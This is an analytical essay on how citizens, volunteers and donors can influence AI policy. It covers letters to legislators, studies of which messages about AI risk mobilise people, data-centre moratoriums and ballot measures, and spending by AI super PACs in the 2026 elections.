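Form emails were already easy to discount, and AI has made personal emails nearly as easy to produce. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails on six policy issues to over 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails almost as often as to the students' emails, and the reply rates differed by less than two percentage points. GPT-3 was far weaker than today's free models, so a legislator's office now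 has little chance of telling AI-written emails from human ones by style.

A reply doesn't show that a lawmaker was persuaded, and the experiment didn't track votes. But its result could undermine one reason letters have influence, which is that a thoughtful letter used to take an hour and so showed that the writer cared. If a campaign can produce 5,000 different letters in an afternoon, offices may reasonably give less weight to all letters, including those people wrote themselves.

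Some legislators seem to have discounted mass messages even before AI. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, found that the volume of messages had no effect on how they responded to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. Its explanation is that an extra email takes almost no effort to send, so legislators go by whether they trust the sender. This is consistent with the Michigan result, where real constituents spoke to their own legislator's office and additional calls had no further effect. But it suggests that sending many identical emails about an obscure AI bill could backfire.

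Better prose may not help much either. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.5 million petitions on Change.org, which had introduced an AI writing tool, and found that the tool changed the petitions but not how well they did.

So a constituent should include details that a machine or a distant campaign can't easily supply, such as an address in the district, a job that AI has changed, or a question about a named bill that calls for an answer. A phone call or a visit to a local office is even harder to mass-produce. The requests in New Hampshire and Michigan also concerned specific bills, while many of the ready-made letters that AI safety groups offer online describe the danger in general terms without naming a bill the lawmaker could vote for.

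Contacting a politician is fairly common. The economist Lucy Page cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans said they had done so in the past year, and 40% in the past five years. Hardly any of them would have raised AI, so part of a campaigner's task is to persuade people who already contact politicians to write about it.

### Which warnings move people to act

A person can have more effect by persuading others to act than by acting alone, if they find a message that works. Most research on messages about AI compares warnings about different risks, such as job losses or human extinction.

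Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has run the most relevant trial so far. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. For the trial, which came out in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. They had published their plan of analysis beforehand, which made it harder to pick out convenient results. On an index of how strongly each harm moved people to act, the scores included:

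| Harm from AI | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index seems to be relative, with the strongest subject at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The trial also offered participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it, which is better evidence of behaviour than a stated intention. But that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show that people who read about extinction signed less often than the rest.

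Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for extinction in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Overall, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

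This method forces people to choose between messages, so it can't show whether even the most popular of the 18 would get them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues found a sign in their own focus groups that concern may not lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw job losses as a political matter. That may be why jobs came first in the American ranking but scored only 58 on the British index. The American themes didn't include environmental damage.

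Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages are weak partly because people avoid thinking about death and engage more with dangers that resemble something in their own lives. They conclude that campaigners should talk about harms that are close to home. An older experiment on climate change makes this less certain. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, a review for education campaigners, reports that Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline sent emails to 101,451 people. Some emails included a paragraph about how climate change threatened the reader's own health or food supply. These paragraphs made readers more favourable to environmental policy, but the health paragraph reduced petition signatures by 13% and the food paragraph reduced them by 15%. Levine and Kline argue that a personal threat makes people feel short of time and money, and therefore less willing to give either.

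Those threats were concrete and personal, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, but they still reduced participation. The people on Levine and Kline's list were potential supporters of an environmental group, who may have needed less convincing than the general public. Either way, a message can persuade people and still make them less likely to take part, so someone recruiting for an AI campaign has reason to count signatures or attendance as well as agreement.

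Some people who work on AI's present harms worry that talking about extinction distracts the public from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. So campaigners can warn about extinction without undermining campaigns about present harms, even if the warning brings in few recruits.

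The cause people are asked to support also matters. A reader who is angry about a data centre's water use may sign a petition on AI regulation but lose interest once the water problem is solved. A campaign for safety testing of frontier models needs to know whether its new members want safety testing. The two studies didn't follow people long enough to find out whether they wanted what they were asked to support.

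### How people ask, and whether they think it helps

The way someone asks can matter as much as the subject. Magee describes an experiment by the political scientist Hahrie Han with 3,750 members of a health-care campaign. When members received a standard email asking them to sign a pledge, 3.7% signed. The rate was 8.9% when the email mentioned the member's earlier contact with the group, and 11.0% when it quoted the member's own words from a past survey. In a related test by phone, 1.4% of people who got the standard invitation came to the next event, compared with 11.0% of those whom callers reminded of their past participation and asked for advice on improving the events.

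In a similar earlier experiment with 166 pedestrians, Han found that 68% gave money when the fundraiser mentioned growing up near a lake that was now polluted, compared with 49% for a factual appeal. The samples in these studies were small or already sympathetic, but anyone can use the method. A person who writes to ten friends and mentions in each letter something the friend once said about AI is using a technique that roughly tripled the response in Han's later study.

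Researchers at the London School of Economics worked with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion to test Facebook advertisements that either urged people to come to local climate events or invited them politely. The experiment reached over 350,000 users in three British cities, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). The title of the resulting paper, *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026), suggests that urging people may work better than inviting them politely.

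Whether a request succeeds can also depend on whether people believe their contribution will matter. Magee reports that Levine and Cindy Kam tested this indirectly with letters asking 11,895 potential supporters of a health-care group for money. Adding a paragraph about the group's future plans raised donations, but adding one about its past successes didn't. When Levine and Kam questioned people about this, mentions of past success made some of them wonder what difference their own gift would make.

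Climate researchers have tested efficacy beliefs more directly. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 short exercises among about 31,000 Americans. The most consistently effective one told people that collective action works and that taking part feels good. It raised participation in some kinds of advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Because the exercise combined two ideas, the study can't show how much of the increase came from the belief in collective action. Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues (2025) also tested 17 exercises, on 7,624 Americans. Some aimed to convince people that their actions had an effect, but those that asked people to imagine the future motivated them most.

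A stronger belief that they can make a difference probably makes people more likely to act, though other things help too. This gives some support to the worry that people who think they have no say over AI will make that true by not taking part. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who felt he could do nothing to control AI, might respond better to a date, a bill number and the name of an undecided legislator than to another warning. But a campaign that makes people too optimistic, by promising each caller a decisive role, will disappoint most of them, and they may not call again.

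### What one day could be worth

Suppose that a bill on AI safety is before a state house with 110 members, like Michigan's, and needs 56 votes. Someone spends a day writing to their representative and persuading nine neighbours in the same district to write too. At the 11% success rate of Han's best email, finding nine people would take about 80 requests, but asking neighbours in person should take fewer. If the state senate and the governor are ready to accept the bill, the expected value of the day is:

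effect × closeness × value of the bill

At the Michigan experiment's average of half a percentage point per message, ten messages would raise the chance that the representative votes yes by 5 points. They might raise it by the full 12 points if a few messages work as well as many. The effect should be smaller for a bill with lobbyists on both sides, so a reasonable middle estimate is 1 point, with a range from 0.1 to 10.

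Closeness is the chance that this representative's vote decides the result, which happens if exactly 55 of the other 109 members vote yes. As with the vote in the town, it depends on a forecast and how uncertain the forecast is. If m is the expected number of yes votes among the others and the standard deviation is 10, the chance is about:

1/(10 × √(2π)) × e^(−½ × ((55 − m)/10)²)

The chance is 1 in 28 with 60 expected yes votes, 1 in 570 with 80 (the middle case here), and 1 in 75,000 with 95.

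The bill's value is the hardest to judge. *Writing Your Representatives* argues that a federal version of California's or New York's law on frontier AI would be worth $58 million. A state bill could be worth much less if it only repeats what companies already do, or much more if it prevents a disaster or other states copy it. The range used here is $1 million to $1 billion, with $50 million in the middle.

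The middle figures give 0.01 × 1/570 × $50 million, or about $880 for the day. Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Input | Range | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the representative | 0.1 to 10 points | $88 to $8,800 |
| Closeness of the vote | 1 in 75,000 to 1 in 28 | $7 to $18,000 |
| Value of the bill | $1 million to $1 billion | $18 to $18,000 |

The closeness of the vote contributes the most uncertainty. Its range spans a factor of about 2,700, compared with 1,000 for the bill's value and 100 for the effect of contact. The experiments measured only that effect, so even a perfect experiment would leave most of the uncertainty. The ranges are judgements, and someone with firmer views about the bill or the vote could narrow them. The estimated value of the day runs from about a cent, with every input at its lowest, to $3.6 million, with every input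 at its highest.

The estimate also assumes that the bill would do good. If the writer is only 75% sure of that, the value halves to $440, as it did for the vote in the town.

*Writing Your Representatives* makes a similar calculation from past voting records. It estimates that changing one outcome in Michigan's legislature takes about 17,000 messages (90% range: 6,200 to 130,000). In the example here, changing the outcome takes about 28,000 messages for the close vote, which is within that range, and about 570,000 for the safe one. For Congress, the post estimates 2.2 million messages (range: 810,000 to 17 million). This figure is more speculative because it scales up the state results by population, then doubles them because Congress gets more attention.

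Choosing which vote to target therefore matters far more than sending extra letters. The same day's work is 20 times as useful on the bill with 60 expected yes votes as on the one with 80, whereas recruiting twice as many neighbours would at most double its effect. The chance that one vote decides the result can be higher still in a committee, which usually has to approve a bill before the full house votes. Suppose a bill needs eight yes votes from a 15-member committee. One member's vote decides the committee's result about one time in six if eight of the other 14 are expected to vote yes, with a standard deviation of two, though the bill must still pass the house.

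A resident can also fairly easily investigate how close a vote is likely to be. Most American state legislatures begin their sessions in January, and many publish some bills beforehand. The resident can look up which committee will hear an AI bill, check whether their own representative sits on it, and phone the office to ask how the representative plans to vote. If the representative is undecided, that office is a good one to write to, and the neighbours' letters should arrive before the hearing.

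## Data centres and the 2026 elections

Residents can influence decisions about AI locally as well as in the state house, because developers usually need local permission to build data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. In 2026 hundreds of American towns and counties argued over data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. AI was also an issue in November's elections to Congress. Two rival groups of super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates, spent more than $100 million in those elections.

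### How residents can stop or change a project

The rules differ between states, but a dispute usually goes through some of these stages:

1. A developer asks to rezone land or applies for a permit, and the local authority publishes a notice with the date of a hearing. Some companies have officials sign non-disclosure agreements beforehand, so residents may hear about a project late.
2. Residents speak at the hearing, before the planning board or council votes.
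3. Opponents collect signatures. An ordinary petition only asks the council to act, but in many places a petition with enough valid signatures forces a public vote.
4. The council may adopt a moratorium, a temporary halt that gives it time to write permanent rules. In North Carolina, moratoriums have stopped local governments from accepting or approving new rezoning requests, special-use permits and site plans, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*.
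5. In a referendum, voters decide whether to adopt a ban, a size limit or some other rule.

A crowded meeting can make the later stages unnecessary, at least for a while. On 7 May 2026, more than 350 residents came to the monthly meeting of the town board in Lysander, New York, to oppose a 300-megawatt data centre. The board adopted a six-month moratorium, the Rockefeller Institute reports. A month later, Seattle's council voted to freeze new large data centres after receiving more than 98,000 emails, according to *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, an article by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment. Both votes were unanimous, so we can't tell from them how few people would have been enough.

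Higher authorities can overrule local governments. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reported that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator wrote that they had no power to adopt one and threatened legal action. Developers have sued over other moratoriums, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced theirs in response, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

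### A ban in Monterey Park and a late vote in Port Washington

In Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, the formal process for banning data centres took three months. On 4 March 2026 the city drafted a resolution to ask voters whether to prohibit them. California lets a council put such a question on the ballot without a petition, so opponents who had persuaded their councillors didn't need to collect signatures. The council had approved the measure by 11 March, according to the sources listed in Ballotpedia's *Monterey Park, California, Measure NDC, Prohibit Data Centers Measure (June 2026)*, and added it to an election already due on 2 June. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reported that early results pointed to an easy win for the ban, which is permanent.

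Three neighbouring cities, Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park, adopted moratoriums, and a fourth, Alhambra, banned data centres through its zoning code, according to Governing (2026). A developer refused in one of these cities would therefore have had trouble building in another nearby.

The vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, came too late to stop the data centre project that prompted it. Vantage Data Centers, OpenAI and Oracle were already building a $15 billion campus there with city tax incentives. Opponents got a question onto the April 2026 ballot, and business groups sued. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reported that city officials largely agreed with the business groups but said they had no choice about holding the vote. A judge let the vote go ahead but warned that a court could still invalidate the result.

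The Port Washington measure passed by about two to one. It requires voters' approval for any future data-centre tax incentive above $10 million, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. It may change the terms of the next project there, but it doesn't stop the current one.

### What voters decided on 3 November

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to a count in the National Law Review. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

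Other totals differ slightly. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit put the number of cities that voted for restrictions at 43. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* cited a tracker with 46 measures, of which 33 proposed limits and 13 would have allowed data centres. All 33 limits were on course to pass, and 11 of the 13 permissive measures were on course to fail. These were early results, and the definition of a data-centre measure probably varies between trackers.

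Many of the measures only set a cap or a pause. The most common type, especially in the Midwest, limits a data centre's electricity demand, typically to 25 megawatts. Others last for a fixed period such as 180 days, require voters' consent for big projects, or change the terms of tax incentives. Some reports exaggerated what the measures do. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, wrote that voters everywhere except Harwood had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities, and Mother Jones republished the article.

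A 25-megawatt cap allows an ordinary data centre but rules out the campuses of hundreds of megawatts that AI companies want most. The cap may not keep those companies away altogether. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, facing delays at their largest sites, have been looking for projects of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the cap.

Permanent bans were rare before November too. A National League of Cities tracker listed 76 local governments that had tried to restrict data centres, and only three of them had adopted permanent bans, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*.

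Mother Jones also reports that 77% of voters "rejected data center development". That figure must include people who voted for a cap or a pause and might welcome a smaller project. The places that voted weren't typical, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which need organised opponents of data centres. But 40 of the 41 results went the same way, which is hard to explain unless many people who had never joined a campaign agreed with those who had.

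### How much capacity the opposition has delayed

These votes matter for AI development only if they hold back computing capacity, and the published figures on that seem far apart. Data Center Watch, a research project, tracks the value of data centre projects blocked or delayed by local opposition. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported a total of $156 billion for all of 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reported about $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone, across at least 75 projects. The total fell to $68 billion in the second quarter, across 45 projects.

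A widely repeated claim is that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts are due in 2027. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The claim comes from an audit by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres. Tom's Hardware described the audit before the election in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The claim is slightly wrong because local moratoriums accounted for only about 1.5 of the 2.3 gigawatts, and New York's statewide pause accounted for the other 0.8.

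The two sets of figures measure different things. Data Center Watch counts a project's full value whether opponents stopped it or delayed it by a few months, and some of the projects might have failed anyway for lack of money or electricity. The audit examined only whether a moratorium would make a project late. Few of the projects due in 2027 were still vulnerable to one, since 22 of the 38 gigawatts were already under construction and most of the rest had financing. When a town stops a project at the planning stage, it mostly affects capacity for 2028 or later, so the project would add to Data Center Watch's total now but hardly change a forecast for 2027.

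Both firms also have commercial interests in the subject. Data Center Watch belongs to the consultancy 10a Labs, which helps clients assess political risks to large data centres and so benefits if those risks seem serious. SemiAnalysis sells a model of the industry to people who invest in it. Its forecasts are at least easier to check, because people can see whether each site opens on time.

### Why most moratoriums miss

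A moratorium usually stops only new applications. Once a developer has permission, it may have a vested right, which is a legal right to finish the project under the old rules. States differ on when this right begins. In many, the developer must hold a permit and have started substantial work, but some protect a developer from the day it files a complete application.

A moratorium can delay a data centre only if it covers the site, applies to that kind of building and is still in force when the developer needs approval. Most fail at least one of these conditions. SemiAnalysis found that 45 moratoriums in Michigan affected almost no planned capacity. A Google campus in the state, for example, is on industrial land already zoned for data processing. In Brownsville, Texas, the city's moratorium didn't apply to a planned SpaceX data centre because the city had removed the site from its boundaries.

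The audit did find some pauses that worked. A township in Pennsylvania adopted its pause before the developer NorthPoint applied for a zoning exception, which delayed local approval into the following year. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

For this reason, some communities now act before a developer proposes a data centre. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that the town council of Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August after developers approached neighbouring towns, though it had received no proposal itself. Residents elsewhere can ask their council whether its zoning code mentions data centres, and propose a limit if it doesn't.

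*Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns that developers may respond to local restrictions by moving to nearby states with weaker rules. Archie Hall of The Economist, after a reporting trip to Michigan and Ohio, guessed that moratoriums affect where companies build data centres more than whether they build them. A company can train a model almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity, so a move may delay the company without changing what it builds. The National Law Review notes that sites with existing approvals seem to be gaining value because they face less new competition, so new limits may even help some owners.

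### States, and the forecasts after the election

State governments can delay far more data-centre development than towns can. The 2.3-gigawatt figure excluded projects affected by a pause in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits for data-centre projects. The law firm Bracewell expected the pause to last until mid-December, when a review of the electricity grid was due to end.

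Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the moratoriums, reports that Texas then elected a Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to continue the pause until legislators adopt new protections. It quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45% of planned American capacity is in states where Democrats are likely to restrict data centres further, including about 25% in Texas. Restrictions would probably stop or delay only part of that capacity.

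EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reported that, within two weeks of the election, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. The reasons were slower revenue growth at AI companies, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity, two and a half times the 2.3 gigawatts in the October audit. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum, doubted that these reasons, including "election-related data center delays", justified so large a cut, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*.

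Many projects would be late even without local opposition. The Week's *Data centers* lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, and limits on the grid. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported the research firm Sightline Climate's estimate that up to half of the data centres due worldwide in 2026 could be delayed. In June, SemiAnalysis disputed such claims because its own forecasts for North America had changed by less than 5% in six months.

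The evidence up to October suggests that local opponents changed many sites but slowed the industry as a whole by a few per cent at most. State pauses could have a much larger effect, especially if Texas keeps its own, but governors can end them quickly.

### The case for building, and what a planning vote leaves open

Supporters of data centres say the centres bring tax revenue, construction work and investment. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, argued that refusing them would send those benefits to Virginia or overseas, and could leave Americans' data in China. Carolina Journal also quotes the head of the state's chamber of commerce, who thinks even a temporary pause discourages investors by making the rules less predictable.

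Some towns have used their power to refuse data centres to bargain for benefits. St. Louis got about $15 million in community benefits, including money for transport, for supporting one project. In Louisiana, Meta is paying for electricity under an agreement that the utility, Entergy, claims will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years (Tom's Hardware, *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*, 2026). Entergy has an interest in making that claim, but residents can ask for this kind of deal. People who want the tax revenue but not the noise may do better with a strict permit than with a ban.

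Local limits on data centres do not in themselves make AI models safer. A planning board can consider noise, water, traffic and electricity, but it cannot require tests for dangerous capabilities or stop a company from releasing a model. A quiet data centre that recycles its water can still be used to train a dangerous model. Slower construction might give safety researchers more time, provided it doesn't just help a less careful rival.

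Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of March 2026 would connect the two issues by halting construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. Those who want data centres would then have a reason to support safety legislation. Mondaq reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June.

The two causes can also conflict. In Alabama's second congressional district, Public First, the super PAC network that favours stricter AI regulation, spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary. Marques supports data centres, and he lost the general election, during which the League of Conservation Voters spent $300,000 on digital advertisements blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. A voter who cared about both model safety and electricity bills would have heard opposite advice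 from the two groups, each with a plausible reason.

### The super PACs' results

Leading the Future, the other large network, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First's include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. NDTV Profit's report, published in the week of the election, gives these results:

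| Network | Spending | Candidates who won seats in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own figures | 10 of 17 |

Two candidates, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, were in races that were still undecided. If both won, Leading the Future's final total would be 43 wins out of 48.

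These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from official records up to late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, where party loyalty can't decide the result and outside money probably matters more.

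Several widely quoted totals also combine AI money with cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that super PACs from the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races called by the morning after the election. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat. In the nine defeats White describes, the AI groups spent only about $7 million, most of it for Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Elon Musk's spending of more than $445 million was also separate from the AI networks'.

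Even the AI money went to opposing sides. In Colorado's eighth district, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's 2024 AI law. The district was competitive, so the money might have mattered, but many Republican incumbents lost that night.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. But because of the filibuster, a network needs far fewer allies to block legislation than to pass it.

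### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's law on frontier AI, lost the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. Sledge's analysis of official filings gives a combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' spending in primaries.

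Leading the Future seemed to have shown that writing an AI law could end a legislator's chances of higher office. But it isn't clear that super PAC spending caused the candidate's defeat, since his supporters' super PAC outspent his opponents' by nearly two to one. He might have lost without any of that spending, or lost by more without Public First's support.

Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the victory. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out after OpenAI employees strongly objected. The second $25 million was more than three times what Leading the Future had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again.

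### Whether people were voting about AI

In a nationwide poll reported the day after the election, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped shape important races, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress.

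The swing to the Democrats has other good explanations. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* noted. A voter can call several issues crucial, and the question doesn't show that anyone would have chosen a different candidate if AI had not come up. Many who had already decided to vote Democratic may have agreed that data centres were important too.

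The parties' positions also overlapped. In Michigan's Senate race, the Republican Mike Rogers supported a one-year statewide moratorium and his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, supported local and state pauses. A voter who cared only about stopping data centres had little reason to prefer either candidate. In September, Data Center Watch reported limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decided elections.

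AI is also hard to separate from the cost of living as an election issue. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people he met on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. If voters think data centres raise their bills, those who name AI in a poll and those who name the cost of living may have the same complaint.

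The local measures are better evidence of what voters wanted, because they concerned only data centres. A good test of the effect on congressional races would compare the swing in places with a disputed project to the swing in similar places without one. If AI changed many votes, the swing should be larger near the projects, particularly where the two candidates disagreed about them.

### What one voter, volunteer or donor added

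Most of the local results were so lopsided that a single vote had almost no chance of deciding them. In the earlier example of a town voting on a data centre, one vote would have only about a 1 in 3 billion chance of breaking a tie if polls predicted 77% support. The people who put these measures on the ballot had far more influence than any single voter, because there would have been no vote without them.

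Suppose a petition needs 1,000 valid signatures. The organisers expect to collect about 1,200, with a standard deviation of 200, and one volunteer collects 120 of them. The petition would fail without that volunteer's signatures if the final total is between 1,000 and 1,119, which has about a 19% chance of happening. If the vote is then almost certain to pass, the volunteer has nearly a one-in-five chance of being the reason the town gets a new rule. The chance is lower if the other volunteers would have worked longer to fill the gap. The rule also matters only if it is adopted before the project has its approvals.

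Persuading one official can also be decisive. Maine was one vote in its House of Representatives away from becoming the first state with a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. A few constituents could have changed the outcome by persuading one member, and this would have affected far more capacity than a town controls.

Volunteers in the congressional races probably had less effect per hour, at least in the general election. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that calls, visits and advertisements in general elections change very few people's choice of candidate. Persuasion worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels don't decide people's votes. Volunteers can still raise turnout among their candidate's supporters.

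The Bores race is the clearest example of how much influence a donor can have. Federal law limited each person to giving a campaign $3,500 per election, and matching Public First's $15 million would have taken 150,000 gifts of $100. But small donors had one advantage, because candidates pay less than super PACs for the same television time close to an election. As a result, $100 given to the campaign bought more advertising than $100 given to Public First.

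Any estimate of such a gift's value depends on guesses. Suppose an extra $1 million would have raised Bores's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. A gift of $100 would then have raised it by 1 in 500,000. If having him in Congress were worth $50 million to the public, the gift would have been worth the $100 it cost. Someone who thought he would help pass a strong federal law might put the value ten times higher, and someone who expected the Senate to block any such law might put it close to zero.

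His defeat doesn't prove that donating to him was a mistake. A candidate with a 40% chance of winning usually loses, so one defeat can't show whether that estimate was right. It does give donors some reason to lower the guess of 2 points per million, because a large advantage in super PAC money was not enough to win. A big gift to one side may also lead others to give to the opponent, which reduces its net effect. Someone deciding whether to support a similar candidate in 2028 could ask how close the primary is and how much each side has already raised, since an early gift to a campaign with little money is likely to matter more than a late one to a campaign with millions.

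## Employees, campaigners and lawmakers who acted early

Voters and donors usually join an effort that somebody else has started. A few employees, campaigners and legislators took up AI safety before many others were interested. Some of the changes they wanted came later, but that doesn't show that their efforts were the cause.

### A letter to the prime minister

In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked him to support a bill banning superintelligence and to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Eleven weeks later, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a G20 agreement on AI. The signatories could claim to have persuaded him, but the timing alone does not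 show that they did.

To test this claim through process tracing, researchers check whether the other events it implies also happened, and whether a rival explanation fits the facts better. The strongest rival explanation is that advice from the government's AI Security Institute and a series of cyberattacks changed Burnham's mind. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he cited both. One attack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before.

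| Fact | If the letter persuaded him | If advice and attacks did |
|---|---|---|
| The letter came before his announcement | Certain | Likely, since campaigners often write such letters |
| The government refused in September to back the ban | Somewhat surprising | Expected |
| He chose the G20 as the forum | Expected | Likely, since Britain was about to lead it |
| He cited the institute and the attacks | Possible | Expected |

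Researchers call the date of the letter a "hoop test". The claim would have failed if the letter had come after the decision, but the earlier date gives the claim little support, because everything else that happened before the announcement also passes the test. A "smoking gun" is evidence that is hard to explain unless the claim is true, such as an email in which an official proposed the G20 plan as a reply to the letter.

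Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change our confidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the letter was necessary, or odds of 1 to 4. If Burnham had a 60% chance of citing only advice and attacks if the letter was necessary, and a 90% chance if it wasn't, the odds fall to 1 to 6, or about 14%. An email 20 times more likely if the letter was necessary than if it wasn't would then raise the odds to 20 to 6, or about 77%. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why one revealing document can outweigh many suggestive dates.

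On the public evidence, the letter probably had little to do with Burnham's announcement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, none of which is a ban. There is much better evidence that campaigners influenced which bills came before Parliament. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill that the signatories wanted Burnham to support, and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. This evidence is close to conclusive, since Parliament would not have had this bill without ControlAI.

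### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it knew none of them. Its staff offered each one a briefing on the risk of human extinction from AI, then asked them to sign a public statement supporting binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

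About three full-time advisers did the British parliamentary work over 16 months, which amounts to four years of one person's time, or about 31 signatures per year of work. Counting all of ControlAI's staff, which grew from 9 to 15, would reduce the figure to between 6 and 10, though some of them were working on other countries. The group also had wealthy support, including from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

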